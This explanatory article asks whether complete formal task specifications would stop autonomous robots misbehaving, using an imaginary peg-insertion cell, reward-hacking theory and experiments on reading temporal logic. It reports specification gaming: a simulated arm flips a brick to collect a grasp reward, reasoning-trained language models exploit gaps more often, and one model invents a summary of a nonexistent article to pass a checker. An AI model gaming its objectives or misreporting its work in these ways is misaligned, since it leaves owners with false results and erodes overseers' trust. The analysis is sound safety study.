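# Do complete machine-readable task specifications prevent misbehavior in autonomous robots?

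## What a robot's task specification contains

A task specification states what a robot must achieve, what it must avoid and what it may assume. Robots that assemble, manufacture or repair things often work from machine-readable specifications, which software can interpret and check without human judgment. Robots that tidy kitchens or drive through towns mostly lack them. People have long worried that autonomous machines will follow their instructions to the letter and produce something nobody wanted. One possible remedy is a complete specification, which leaves nothing relevant undecided. It might prevent misbehavior, meaning any conduct that the robot's designers or users would reject, whether or not the specification forbids it.

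Some tasks are harder to specify than others. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, observe that a designer can fairly easily describe what counts as finding the traffic lights in an image puzzle, but that for many other tasks precise mathematical language misses the nuances of what people intend. Assembly looks like an easy case because the parts have drawings, the goal is a physical arrangement, and instruments can measure most of what matters.

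### A cell that inserts a peg

Suppose a factory has a robot cell, a fenced station with a single arm that pushes a steel peg into a hole in an aluminum housing. The cell and its dimensions are imaginary, but inserting pegs into holes accounts for about 40% of assembly tasks, according to *Determining Exception Context in Assembly Operations from Multimodal Data*.

The cell's files begin with geometry. The peg is 50 mm long and 19.95 mm across, and the hole is 30 mm deep and 20.05 mm across. The designer set a tolerance, or permitted deviation from the nominal value, of 0.02 mm either way on each diameter, so that any acceptable peg should enter any acceptable hole. This fit is closer than in some laboratory work, such as the experiments in *Peg-in-Hole Assembly Based on Two-phase Scheme and F/T Sensor for Dual-arm Robot*, which had a maximum clearance of 0.5 mm and a hole 30 mm long.

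A process plan gives the order of work: clamp the housing, insert the peg, fit the cover. The specification also limits the arm's speed to 250 mm per second and its pressing force to 10 newtons, about the weight of a liter of water. *FORGE* (2024), a method for training assembly robots in simulation, takes into account that too much force can damage parts or make them slip in the gripper. Where a tight fit needs a firm push, the part's datasheet often gives the nominal insertion force, and the force limit has to be higher than that.

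Safety zones are regions around the arm in which it must slow down or stop when a sensor detects a person. They matter because most industrial robots follow preprogrammed paths with little awareness of their surroundings. Quality Magazine's *The Need for 3D Imaging Performance Standards for Robotic Assembly* recounts that factories have therefore kept them in cages for most of the robots' history.

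The last part is the completion test, an exact rule for deciding from measurements whether the task is done. Published tasks often state it in words. For a round peg, wbk Institute of Production Science's *Peg in Hole Tasks*, part of a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology benchmark, requires full insertion and no displacement after the robot lets go. Somebody still has to turn these requirements into numbers. In the imaginary cell, a laser sensor above the fixture measures the height h of whatever is beneath it, relative to the rim of the hole. Since the peg is 50 mm long, its depth is d = 50 − h. The software reports success once d has stayed at 29.5 mm or more for two seconds with the gripper open.

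### Four ways to write it down

CAD models, the three-dimensional drawings that engineers make on computers, can hold much of this in one file. The current edition of the exchange standard 10303-242 (ISO, 2025) covers shapes, dimensional and geometrical tolerances, the constraints under which parts mate, the motion of mechanisms and process plans. But a tolerance in such a file is not automatically machine-readable. MBx-IF (2024), a forum that tests how well CAD programs exchange data, distinguishes two ways of storing it. "Tessellated presentation" keeps the exact shape of the annotation, so a person can read "± 0.02" on the screen but software finds only lines and curves. "Semantic representation" stores the value as data attached to a particular piece of the model's geometry (*STEP File Analyzer and Viewer* documentation), so manufacturing and inspection programs can use it directly.

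A planning goal describes the end state, and the software works out the steps to reach it. The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which the engineer lists the facts that hold at the start (the peg is in the tray, the hole is empty), the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and the facts that must hold at the end. Preconditions set the assembly order, so "fit cover" is available only once "peg inserted" is true. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classical planner of this sort searches in advance for a sequence of actions from one fixed starting state. The planner does not produce a controller that reacts to events during the task, such as a dropped peg.

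Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, suits that second purpose. Its basic operators include "eventually", for something that becomes true at some point, and "always", for something that holds along the whole path, in the definitions of *A Survey of Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning* (2024). Signal temporal logic applies them to continuously changing quantities and adds explicit time limits, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) sets out. Two of the peg cell's rules look like this, with □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", f for the contact force in newtons and the time windows in seconds as subscripts:

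$$\Box_{\text{0–20}}\,(f \le 10)$$

$$\Diamond_{\text{0–20}}\;\Box_{\text{0–2}}\,(d \ge 29.5)$$

In English, the upper formula requires the contact force to be at most 10 newtons at every moment of the first 20 seconds. The lower one requires a two-second stretch, beginning within the first 20 seconds, during which the depth is always at least 29.5 mm. Without the inner "always", a peg that touched the bottom and sprang back out would satisfy the formula.

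Signal temporal logic also gives a number, the robustness degree, that measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula. For the force rule, it is the smallest value of 10 − f during the 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 7 newtons scores 3, and one that peaks at 12 scores −2. Engineers can also apply such rules to learned controllers. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses the logic to state operating constraints for large pretrained robot models. In controller synthesis, software constructs a controller that provably satisfies the formulas. These specifications consist of environment assumptions, which are conditions the surroundings must meet, and guarantees, which state how the controller will behave when those conditions hold.

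A reward function is a formula that gives the robot a score at each moment, and a learning program adjusts the robot's behavior to raise the total. *FORGE* writes its force limit as the term

$$-\beta \cdot \max(0,\; f - f_{\max})$$

which is zero up to the threshold and grows more negative with every newton beyond it. The agents in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) keep this reward, with β at 0.2 for peg insertion and a threshold that varies between 5 and 10 newtons during training. With a threshold of 8 newtons, a push of 11 costs 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points at that time step. So the same limit has a different meaning in the two notations. Under the temporal formula a push of 11 newtons is a violation, whatever it achieves. Under the reward it has a price, and a learning program will pay the price if the push earns more than 0.6 points elsewhere.

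### What the specification has to be true of

All these notations describe things a computer can handle: a sensor reading, a force, a symbol in a planner. The factory wants something else, a housing with a peg seated firmly in it. The standard account of how the two connect comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and writing down what a system is for. Zave describes how joint work with Michael Jackson matured into the paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). The definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from that paper separate three kinds of statement. A requirement R expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. A domain assumption W describes how the world is anyway, with or without the machine. A specification S is a condition that the builders can implement directly. The three fit together when

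$$W, S \vdash R$$

that is, when R follows logically from W and S with no further knowledge of the surroundings.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. The requirement is that the car stop at the requested floor. The controlling computer cannot observe the car, only a sensor at the floor and the motor switch. The sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor turns on will therefore stop the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If the brake wears until the car coasts 10 inches, the program still satisfies S, but the car stops 1.75 inches above the floor.

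The peg cell has the same structure. R is that the peg sits at the bottom of the hole and stays there, with both parts undamaged and nobody hurt. S covers what the controller can sense and command: move to the stated position, lower the peg, keep the measured force under 10 newtons, open the gripper, and wait for the computed depth to hold for two seconds. Deducing R from S requires W, which includes at least the assumptions that the housing sits where the file places it, the parts are within tolerance, the sensors read correctly, the peg is 50 mm long, and the object under the laser is the peg. Without the assumption about length, the deduction fails, because a 45 mm peg that jams 5 mm short of the bottom gives the same laser reading as a fully seated 50 mm peg.

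Engineers write W down and also build the robot's surroundings to make it true. NIST, the US standards institute, provides downloadable CAD models of every component of its assembly boards. In the protocol from *Performance measures to benchmark the grasping, manipulation, and assembly of deformable objects*, a mat beside each board fixes the starting position and orientation of every part. Similarly, a safety cage keeps people out of the arm's reach, as W assumes.

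The scheme also gives exact meanings to verification and validation, which people often confuse. Verification checks that the robot meets the specification, and validation checks that the specification describes what people wanted. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides each into two checks. Verification checks whether the program satisfies S, and whether S satisfies R given W. Validation checks whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the domain. Checking the program against S is entirely objective if S is precise enough, and software could in principle do it. Validation has no such procedure, because it compares a document with the world. In Easterbrook's example, the same password program works in an office but fails in a care home where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them.

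### The flipped brick

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a specification in a way its author did not intend. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe a well-known robotic case in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movement almost never produces a stack, so they added smaller rewards for the intermediate steps. The arm earned 0.125 points for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table.

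In one version of the reward, Popov and colleagues mistakenly calculated the brick's height from its bottom face. The arm earned the grasping reward by turning the brick over, which raised that face without lifting the brick. In their table of rewards, they justify the 3 cm rule by saying that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Zave and Jackson would call this a domain assumption, and it is false when the height is measured from the bottom face. Under another version of the reward, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

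In both cases, the reward was an exact formula and the simulator supplied the exact position of each brick, so neither involved vague language or poor sensing. But these rewards were drafts. The researchers noticed the trouble while designing them, and a corrected version did teach the arm to stack. The cases therefore show that a robot can game a precise reward, but not whether enough correction would prevent it.

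The peg cell's completion test has the same kind of mistake. When the hole is empty, the laser reaches the bottom, 30 mm below the rim, so h is −30 and the computed depth is 50 + 30 = 80 mm. Because that is more than 29.5 mm, the cell passes its test before the robot has moved. Adding an upper bound of 30.5 mm fixes this, but the cell would still pass with an empty hole if the gripper were open with one fingertip directly under the laser, 20 mm above the rim.

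### Four kinds of misbehavior

Gaming is one of four ways a robot can do something its users would reject. The other three have different causes, and a better specification helps more against some than others.

| Kind | Does the robot satisfy S? | Example in the peg cell |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes, by a route the author did not intend | The arm holds a fingertip under the laser and never inserts the peg |
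| Execution error | No | The arm overshoots and presses with 15 newtons |
| Harmful side effect | Yes, and the peg is in place | The arm knocks a measuring gauge off the bench on its way |
| Correct execution in an unforeseen situation | Yes | A housing arrives with a crack, and the arm inserts the peg as usual |

Execution error is the most familiar of these to engineers. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm on a simpler task, in which it started out holding the brick and earned a reward only for a finished stack. It succeeded in 98.2% of 1,000 trials. In the rest, it failed to stack the bricks rather than exploiting a loophole in the reward. Rudner and Toner likewise note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm through a failure unrelated to the specification.

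A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not call for. In Rudner and Toner's example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug to a new place within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything around it. The formula given to the robot might reward keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalize slowness or a wrong final position. If the designer leaves out the term for distance from other objects, the robot can deliver the mug perfectly and still break a vase.

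An execution error and an unforeseen situation can look identical from outside. *Determining Exception Context in Assembly Operations from Multimodal Data* describes a test that shifted a square peg in steps of 1 mm, up to 10 mm in each direction. All 40 shifted positions led to failure, and only the unshifted one succeeded. On a factory floor, such a shift could come from an inaccurate grasp, which means the robot has not done what S requires. It could also come from a housing that sits 1 mm from its position in the file, so that W is false even though the robot has done everything S requires. More accurate control fixes the bad grasp, but the misplaced housing needs a better fixture or a specification that has the robot look for the hole first.

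That remedy works only for situations somebody has thought of. Jackson argues that a computer can be treated as a formal system because its makers built it to behave as the manual describes, whereas any general statement about its physical surroundings may have unlimited exceptions. Whoever writes the peg cell's files can add checks for cracks, packing material left in the hole and housings from a different supplier, and each check covers one previously unforeseen situation.

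## The argument that a complete specification leaves nothing to exploit

Most of these failures have a repair. The researchers who trained the Lego-stacking arm corrected its reward, and the peg cell's engineer can add an upper bound on depth or a check for cracks. If the repairs went on until nothing was missing, the robot would seem to have no loophole left. Stated carefully, the argument has four premises:

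1. Coverage: the specification captures everything people want from the robot, including what it must leave unchanged.
2. Surroundings: the real surroundings satisfy the specification's environment assumptions.
3. Test: the test of success passes exactly when the robot has done the task as specified.
4. Controller: the controller satisfies the specification.

Therefore the robot does not misbehave.

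The conclusion follows from the premises, since a robot that meets a specification containing everything its designers and users want gives them nothing to reject. The premise about the test matters most for robots that learn, because training rewards whatever passes the test. A controller mathematically proven to meet the specification could do without a test, although the factory would still need one to decide which housings to ship.

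Even researchers who doubt that anyone can write a complete specification accept that one would leave nothing to exploit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, grant that if an objective completely represents its owner's goals, better optimization will produce more value for the owner. So the argument does not depend on the robot being bad at optimization. Researchers dispute the premises, and different evidence bears on each.

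| Premise | What it requires in the peg cell | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The files mention everything the factory cares about | Whether people can tell what a formula permits; parts that meet their tolerances but do not fit; household work and driving |
| Surroundings | Housings arrive clean, whole and in position | Controllers that satisfy a formula by blocking its assumptions; accidents in robot workplaces |
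| Test | The laser reading passes only when the peg is seated | Skills that exploit a simulator; exact tests compared with learned judges |
| Controller | The arm keeps to its limits and inserts the peg | Controller synthesis; success rates of learned controllers |

The argument depends heavily on the coverage premise, because a robot cannot be relied on to make up for what its specification lacks. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes this point about AI systems in general. An objective function is only a proxy for what people want, but a model cannot distinguish the proxy from the task behind it.

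### Four senses of "complete"

Engineers often produce specifications that are complete in some sense, but "complete" has at least four senses, and the coverage premise depends on the most demanding one.

In software requirements, a specification is complete if every input has a defined response. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* (Menghi, Balai et al., 2024) gives the example of a table of three rules for a car's controller. When the throttle value is above zero, the new speed is the old speed plus that value. When the old speed was 160 km/h, the new speed must be below 160. When the throttle value is below zero, the speed must fall. The table is incomplete because no rule applies if the throttle value is zero and the car is doing 100 km/h. It is also inconsistent, since at 160 km/h with a throttle value of 5, one rule sets the new speed at 165 and another requires it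 to be below 160. Software can find such gaps, although no algorithm can determine completeness for every possible table. A tool by Menghi and colleagues checked the completeness of all 160 tables in their benchmark, with a limit of two hours.

Manufacturers use "complete" in another sense, for a specification that fully defines the product. A shaft's "diameter" could mean the distance between two opposite points or the width of the smallest cylinder that fits around it, and the two differ if the shaft is slightly bent. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2012) calls a specification "complete" only if its measuring operations are all fully defined and in order, which leaves no ambiguity about what to measure. The standard distinguishes this from the part's function, such as running in a sealed hole for 2,000 hours without leaking, and notes that engineers mostly cannot express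 a function as a series of well-defined operations.

Drawings bridge that gap by convention. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2011), a basic standard in the same series, has the reader assume that the designer knows the functional limits with no uncertainty, that the tolerances equal those limits, and that a part works fully within them and not at all outside them. These assumptions are rules for reading a drawing and don't establish how actual parts perform.

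A specification can also be complete about the robot's surroundings, if it states every condition that must hold for the robot's guarantees to apply. Some conditions apply by default. For instance, a standard reference temperature applies to a drawing that uses any part of the ISO system, unless the drawing indicates otherwise. Finally, a specification is complete about what people value if it includes everything the designer cares about.

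The peg cell shows how much these senses differ. Suppose its controller has a defined response to every combination of laser and force readings, with "stop and call the operator" as the default, and the drawings define every dimension and how to measure it. If a metal chip 0.4 mm thick is lying at the bottom of a hole, the peg comes to rest on the chip at a depth of 29.6 mm and passes the 29.5 mm test. The controller's responses and the product are both fully defined, but nobody wrote down that holes must arrive clean.

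No file mentions the measuring gauge either, and the arm can knock it off the bench without exceeding its speed or force limit. So the specification also omits something the designer cares about, and the coverage premise is false.

Stating a condition does not make it true, either. The engineer could complete the list by writing "holes arrive clean", but the surroundings premise would still fail whenever a hole arrived with a chip in it.

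### Listing what should stay unchanged

To protect the gauge, the engineer has to list what the arm must leave alone. AI researchers met a related difficulty, the frame problem, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two formulas, one for an object's color after it is painted and one for its position after it is moved. Someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. It follows that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its color.

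The direct remedy is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action does not affect. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms. A robot cell with 10 actions and 50 properties would need nearly 500.

Logicians found a shorter way: assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this technical version of the problem is more or less solved. Similarly, planners that read PDDL treat any fact missing from an action's listed effects as unchanged. But this assumption only predicts what will stay the same and doesn't prohibit the robot from changing it. The planner can predict that the gauge will stay on the bench, and the real arm can still knock it off.

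If the engineer instead forbade the robot to change anything outside the task, the rule would forbid too much, because inserting a peg also warms the motors and wears the gripper's pads. The word "anything" is also unclear. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on, so flipping one switch changes a property of every particle in the universe. Somebody therefore has to choose which properties count, and the choice depends on the job. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant change is that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard.

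A complete specification is easier to write for a factory, where fences, fixtures and bare benches help limit the relevant facts and make them known in advance. *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), an abstract for a workshop on logical solutions, observes that one can write out the axioms when there are only a few actions and properties, but that their number becomes unmanageable for a general database of common sense. Critics of classical AI likewise say that its successes came in small worlds where the set of relevant facts was fixed and known in advance.

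### When a simplified reward is safe

Suppose the list still leaves something out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a robot can safely maximize a reward that differs from what people want. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. Let J₁ be the score under the proxy reward and J₂ the score under the true one. The pair of rewards is hackable if the robot has two policies, π and π′, such that

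$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The rewards are unhackable if no change from one policy, π, to another, π′, raises the robot's score while making the owner worse off.

In one example, a person wants an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen cleaned and values each at 1 point. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic (1 point) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (0 points), even though the person prefers the second outcome. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It favors one outcome over another only when more of those two rooms are clean, and a clean kitchen in the other outcome can at most make the two equally valuable to the person.

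Under the same definition, an omission from the peg cell's reward is harmless as long as the loss from the ignored damage is no greater than the value of the inserted peg. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for an inserted peg and ignores a scuff on the housing, which is a loss of 0.3 points to the owner. The worst outcome with the peg inserted is worth 0.7 to the owner, and the best outcome without it is worth 0, so the reward never ranks two outcomes in the wrong order. If the ignored damage is instead a broken gauge, a loss of 5 points, inserting the peg and breaking the gauge is worth −4, and the owner would prefer the robot to do nothing.

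This reassurance fails once the robot can vary how often it does things. For example, a hasty controller might insert every peg and scuff every housing, while a careful one might insert 90% of the pegs, leave the rest alone and never scuff anything.

| Controller | Average reward | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The hasty controller earns more reward even though the omission is small and the owner prefers the careful one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that an almost complete reward is not enough to rule out hacking when the available policies contain an open set, which means roughly that a policy's probabilities can be shifted slightly in any direction. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal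 or nearly predictable policies does not help.

The result is more encouraging when the set of policies is finite. If at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always a reward that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

Whether the stricter theorem applies to a closed work cell therefore depends more on the cell's controller than on its enclosure. An arm that can only run one of 12 fixed programs has a finite set of policies, and an engineer who knew the true value of each could compare all 66 pairs. The theorem for finite sets guarantees that a safe reward exists, but the engineer may not have found it, and the hasty and careful controllers could both be among the 12. The stricter theorem applies to a learned controller whose probabilities can shift continuously during training. The proofs assume a finite number of states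 and actions, so they describe a real arm only approximately.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either the possible policies or the optimization. A temporal formula such as the 10-newton rule can limit the policies, but it excludes only what somebody thought to write down. They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice, because their definition includes policies that a robot would be very unlikely to discover. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes would be very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change.

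### Attributes that the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study how much harm an omission can do. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the owner wants more of each. The robot's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5, so the total value is 20 and the sum of squares is at its limit. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the optimizer raises those two to √50, or about 7.1, and reduces the others to zero.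 The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Write U(s) for the value of a state s to the owner, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the condition that resources suffice. The set

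$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

has to be compact for every level of value u. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. In addition, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes the owner's value below any level one cares to name.

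Part of this result does not apply to a closed cell. Trade-offs exist there, because a faster arm wears its gripper more and risks more scuffs. But the fence limits the losses by keeping people out, so the arm can ruin only housings, tools and itself.

The theorem concerns objectives that keep rising as the listed attributes rise, but the peg cell's completion test is a threshold. Once the peg has stayed at 29.5 mm for two seconds with the gripper open, the robot gains nothing by damaging the gauge to push the peg deeper. A pass-or-fail specification still permits the arm to hit the gauge, but it gives the robot no continuing incentive to do so. That changes if the factory adds a reward for speed, because the quickest path may run through the gauge.

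If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and the objective assigns the listed attributes the same value as the owner does, then any gain in the objective is a gain for the owner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that this is hard to achieve when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. The approach suits factories well because people can keep some attributes in a robot cell fixed themselves, for example by clamping the housing and moving the gauge to another room.

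### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers see the same difficulty in agreements between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a robot's reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Ideally, a complete contingent contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world, perfectly aligning the worker's incentives with the employer's goals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also relates reward design to the economics of employers and agents.

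Real contracts are incomplete. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably do not intend the farmer to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee every circumstance, writing down even the foreseeable ones takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each of these reasons in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

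People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example similar to that of the mug-carrying robot that breaks a vase. In it, a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room ignores a vase that later appears in its path. A worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for the damage or losing the job.

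A defender of complete specifications can reply that inserting pegs is a narrow task with few attributes to list. This is a good answer to the objection that drafting takes too long, because a factory that will insert 100,000 identical pegs can justify spending weeks on the files. It is a weaker answer to the objection that nobody can verify some of the facts, since a laser that measures height will not detect a hairline crack. Carrying boxes across a room is also a narrow task, but the number of attributes that matter depends on what the robot can affect, not on how short its goal is. The peg cell is easier to specify mainly because the arm can reach so little.

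Unmeasured attributes also affect how strongly a designer should reward the measured ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic model in which a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to students' test scores, because a bonus for scores draws effort away from goals such as creative problem-solving. By the same reasoning, an engineer who cannot measure scuffs may do better not to reward the arm for every second it saves.

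### Stronger optimization finds more gaps

Whether a robot exploits an omission depends partly on how well it searches. The clearest recent evidence comes from language models, not robots. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one setting, a model had to complete several tasks from files, but one file was empty. The scoring program checked only that every answer was present and in the right format. One model noticed this and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

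Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then compared four openly available models with versions of them that had undergone reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at working through problems. In every pair, the trained model exploited its specifications more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

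This evidence concerns only optimization pressure. The researchers built the gaps in on purpose, so their results cannot show whether a complete specification would have prevented the exploits. They also could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that training produces. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an omission is harmless because an earlier controller never exploited it.

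The researchers also tried to close the gaps by telling the models not to use each setting's exploit. This nearly eliminated the exploit in a setting where a model could log invalid sales to meet a quota, but made less difference in the programming tasks. They expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where nobody would know all the possible exploits in advance.

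## Whether people can tell what a formal specification permits

An engineer can close a gap in a specification only after noticing it. The coverage premise, that the specification captures everything people want from the robot, therefore depends on someone being able to read a formula and tell which behavior it allows. Researchers often assume people can do this, because formulas are compact and every symbol has an exact meaning.

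### Experiments on reading formulas

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether 62 adults could tell what a formal specification permits. Some came from the general public and others from research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Each person saw a grid game in which blue agents had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. They also saw a specification, written in signal temporal logic, that limited how blue could move. A specification counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win the game.

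Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. For each case, they could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because a plan could satisfy it and still lose. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

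Participants usually recognized a valid specification, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan and didn't consider the other plans the formula allowed. The same habit would lead reviewers to miss specification gaming. A reviewer who reads "the brick's bottom face is 3 cm above the table" pictures an arm lifting the brick and may not think of an arm turning it over.

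Unfamiliar notation does not explain the errors. The experiment presented specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with indented clauses, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of the specification made no significant difference either, though the longest had only 49 symbols.

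People more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the 13 most familiar people were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

A factory's engineers might do better, since they know their own cell and have more at stake than a few dollars. Specialists in formal methods also seldom check formulas by hand, so their training may not have prepared them for this task. But the researchers could define winning the game exactly, and "seat the peg and damage nothing" is much harder to define.

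Siu also worked on a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which tried to make people think harder. In it, 55 people judged ten specifications each, and the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid". A control group simply answered. Two other groups first had to draw paths for the agent that met the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked whether each path met the specification.

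| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and guessing would have scored 50%. One losing path is enough to prove a specification invalid, but finding three winning paths doesn't show whether the remaining ones also win. Hurley and colleagues think drawing paths may have focused people on a small part of what the formula allowed. One participant used the better method of imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and checking whether the rules would let it.

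Few researchers had previously tested whether people can tell what a formal specification permits. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social science in support, and none tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors. Neider and Roy (2025) repeat the claim in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, listing interpretability as one of temporal logic's two main benefits, although they call writing specifications error-prone.

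### Mistakes in writing formulas

Writing a specification might be easier than reviewing one, because the writer knows what it is supposed to mean. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who already had some exposure to linear temporal logic, which treats time as a sequence of separate moments. In two rounds with students, 47% of the formulas they wrote from English sentences were wrong. Researchers got 28% wrong. Both groups made fewer errors when translating formulas into English, with error rates of 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

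The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose the peg cell's engineer wants the arm to stop whenever a person is in the safety zone:

$$\Box\,(\text{person} \rightarrow \text{stopped})$$

Without the □, the formula applies only to the first moment, when the cell starts up and probably nobody is near it. People also misread "until". In this logic, "the clamp stays closed until the cover is on" requires the cover to go on eventually, but many participants thought such a formula would be satisfied if the clamp stayed closed forever and the cover never went on.

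A third mistake takes longer to see. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula requiring a red light to be on at exactly one moment, which need not be the first. One answer was equivalent to this, with ○ for "from the next moment" and ¬ for "not":

$$\Diamond\,(\text{red} \land \bigcirc\Box\,\neg\text{red})$$

From the inside out, □¬red means that the light is off from some moment onward, and ○ starts that stretch one moment later. The part in parentheses therefore means "the light is on now and never again". The ◇ requires this to be true at some moment. Consider a run in which the light is on at moments 1 and 3 and off at all others:

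| Moment | Light | Is it off at every later moment? | Is the part in parentheses true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | No | No |
| 2 | Off | No | No |
| 3 | On | Yes | Yes |
| 4 onward | Off | Yes | No |

Because the part in parentheses is true at moment 3, the run satisfies the formula even though the light came on twice. The formula requires only that there be a last time. A correct version also keeps the light off until then:

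$$\neg\text{red}\;\;\text{until}\;\;(\text{red} \land \bigcirc\Box\,\neg\text{red})$$

The run fails this test because the light is on at moment 1. Fifteen students and two researchers in formal methods made the same mistake. In the peg cell, a formula of the first kind, meant to let the arm press on the peg once, would let it press any number of times as long as it eventually stopped.

### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

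A correctly written rule can be satisfied for the wrong reason. In logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Suppose a rule requires a robot arm to stop whenever its safety sensor reports a person. If the sensor is unplugged and never reports anyone, the rule is satisfied whatever the arm does. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the rule holds only because its trigger never occurs. A controller can even cause this by keeping the trigger from occurring.

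Software can detect the problem by making the rule stricter and checking it again. If "stopped" is replaced by "false", the rule becomes

$$\Box\,(\text{person} \rightarrow \text{false})$$

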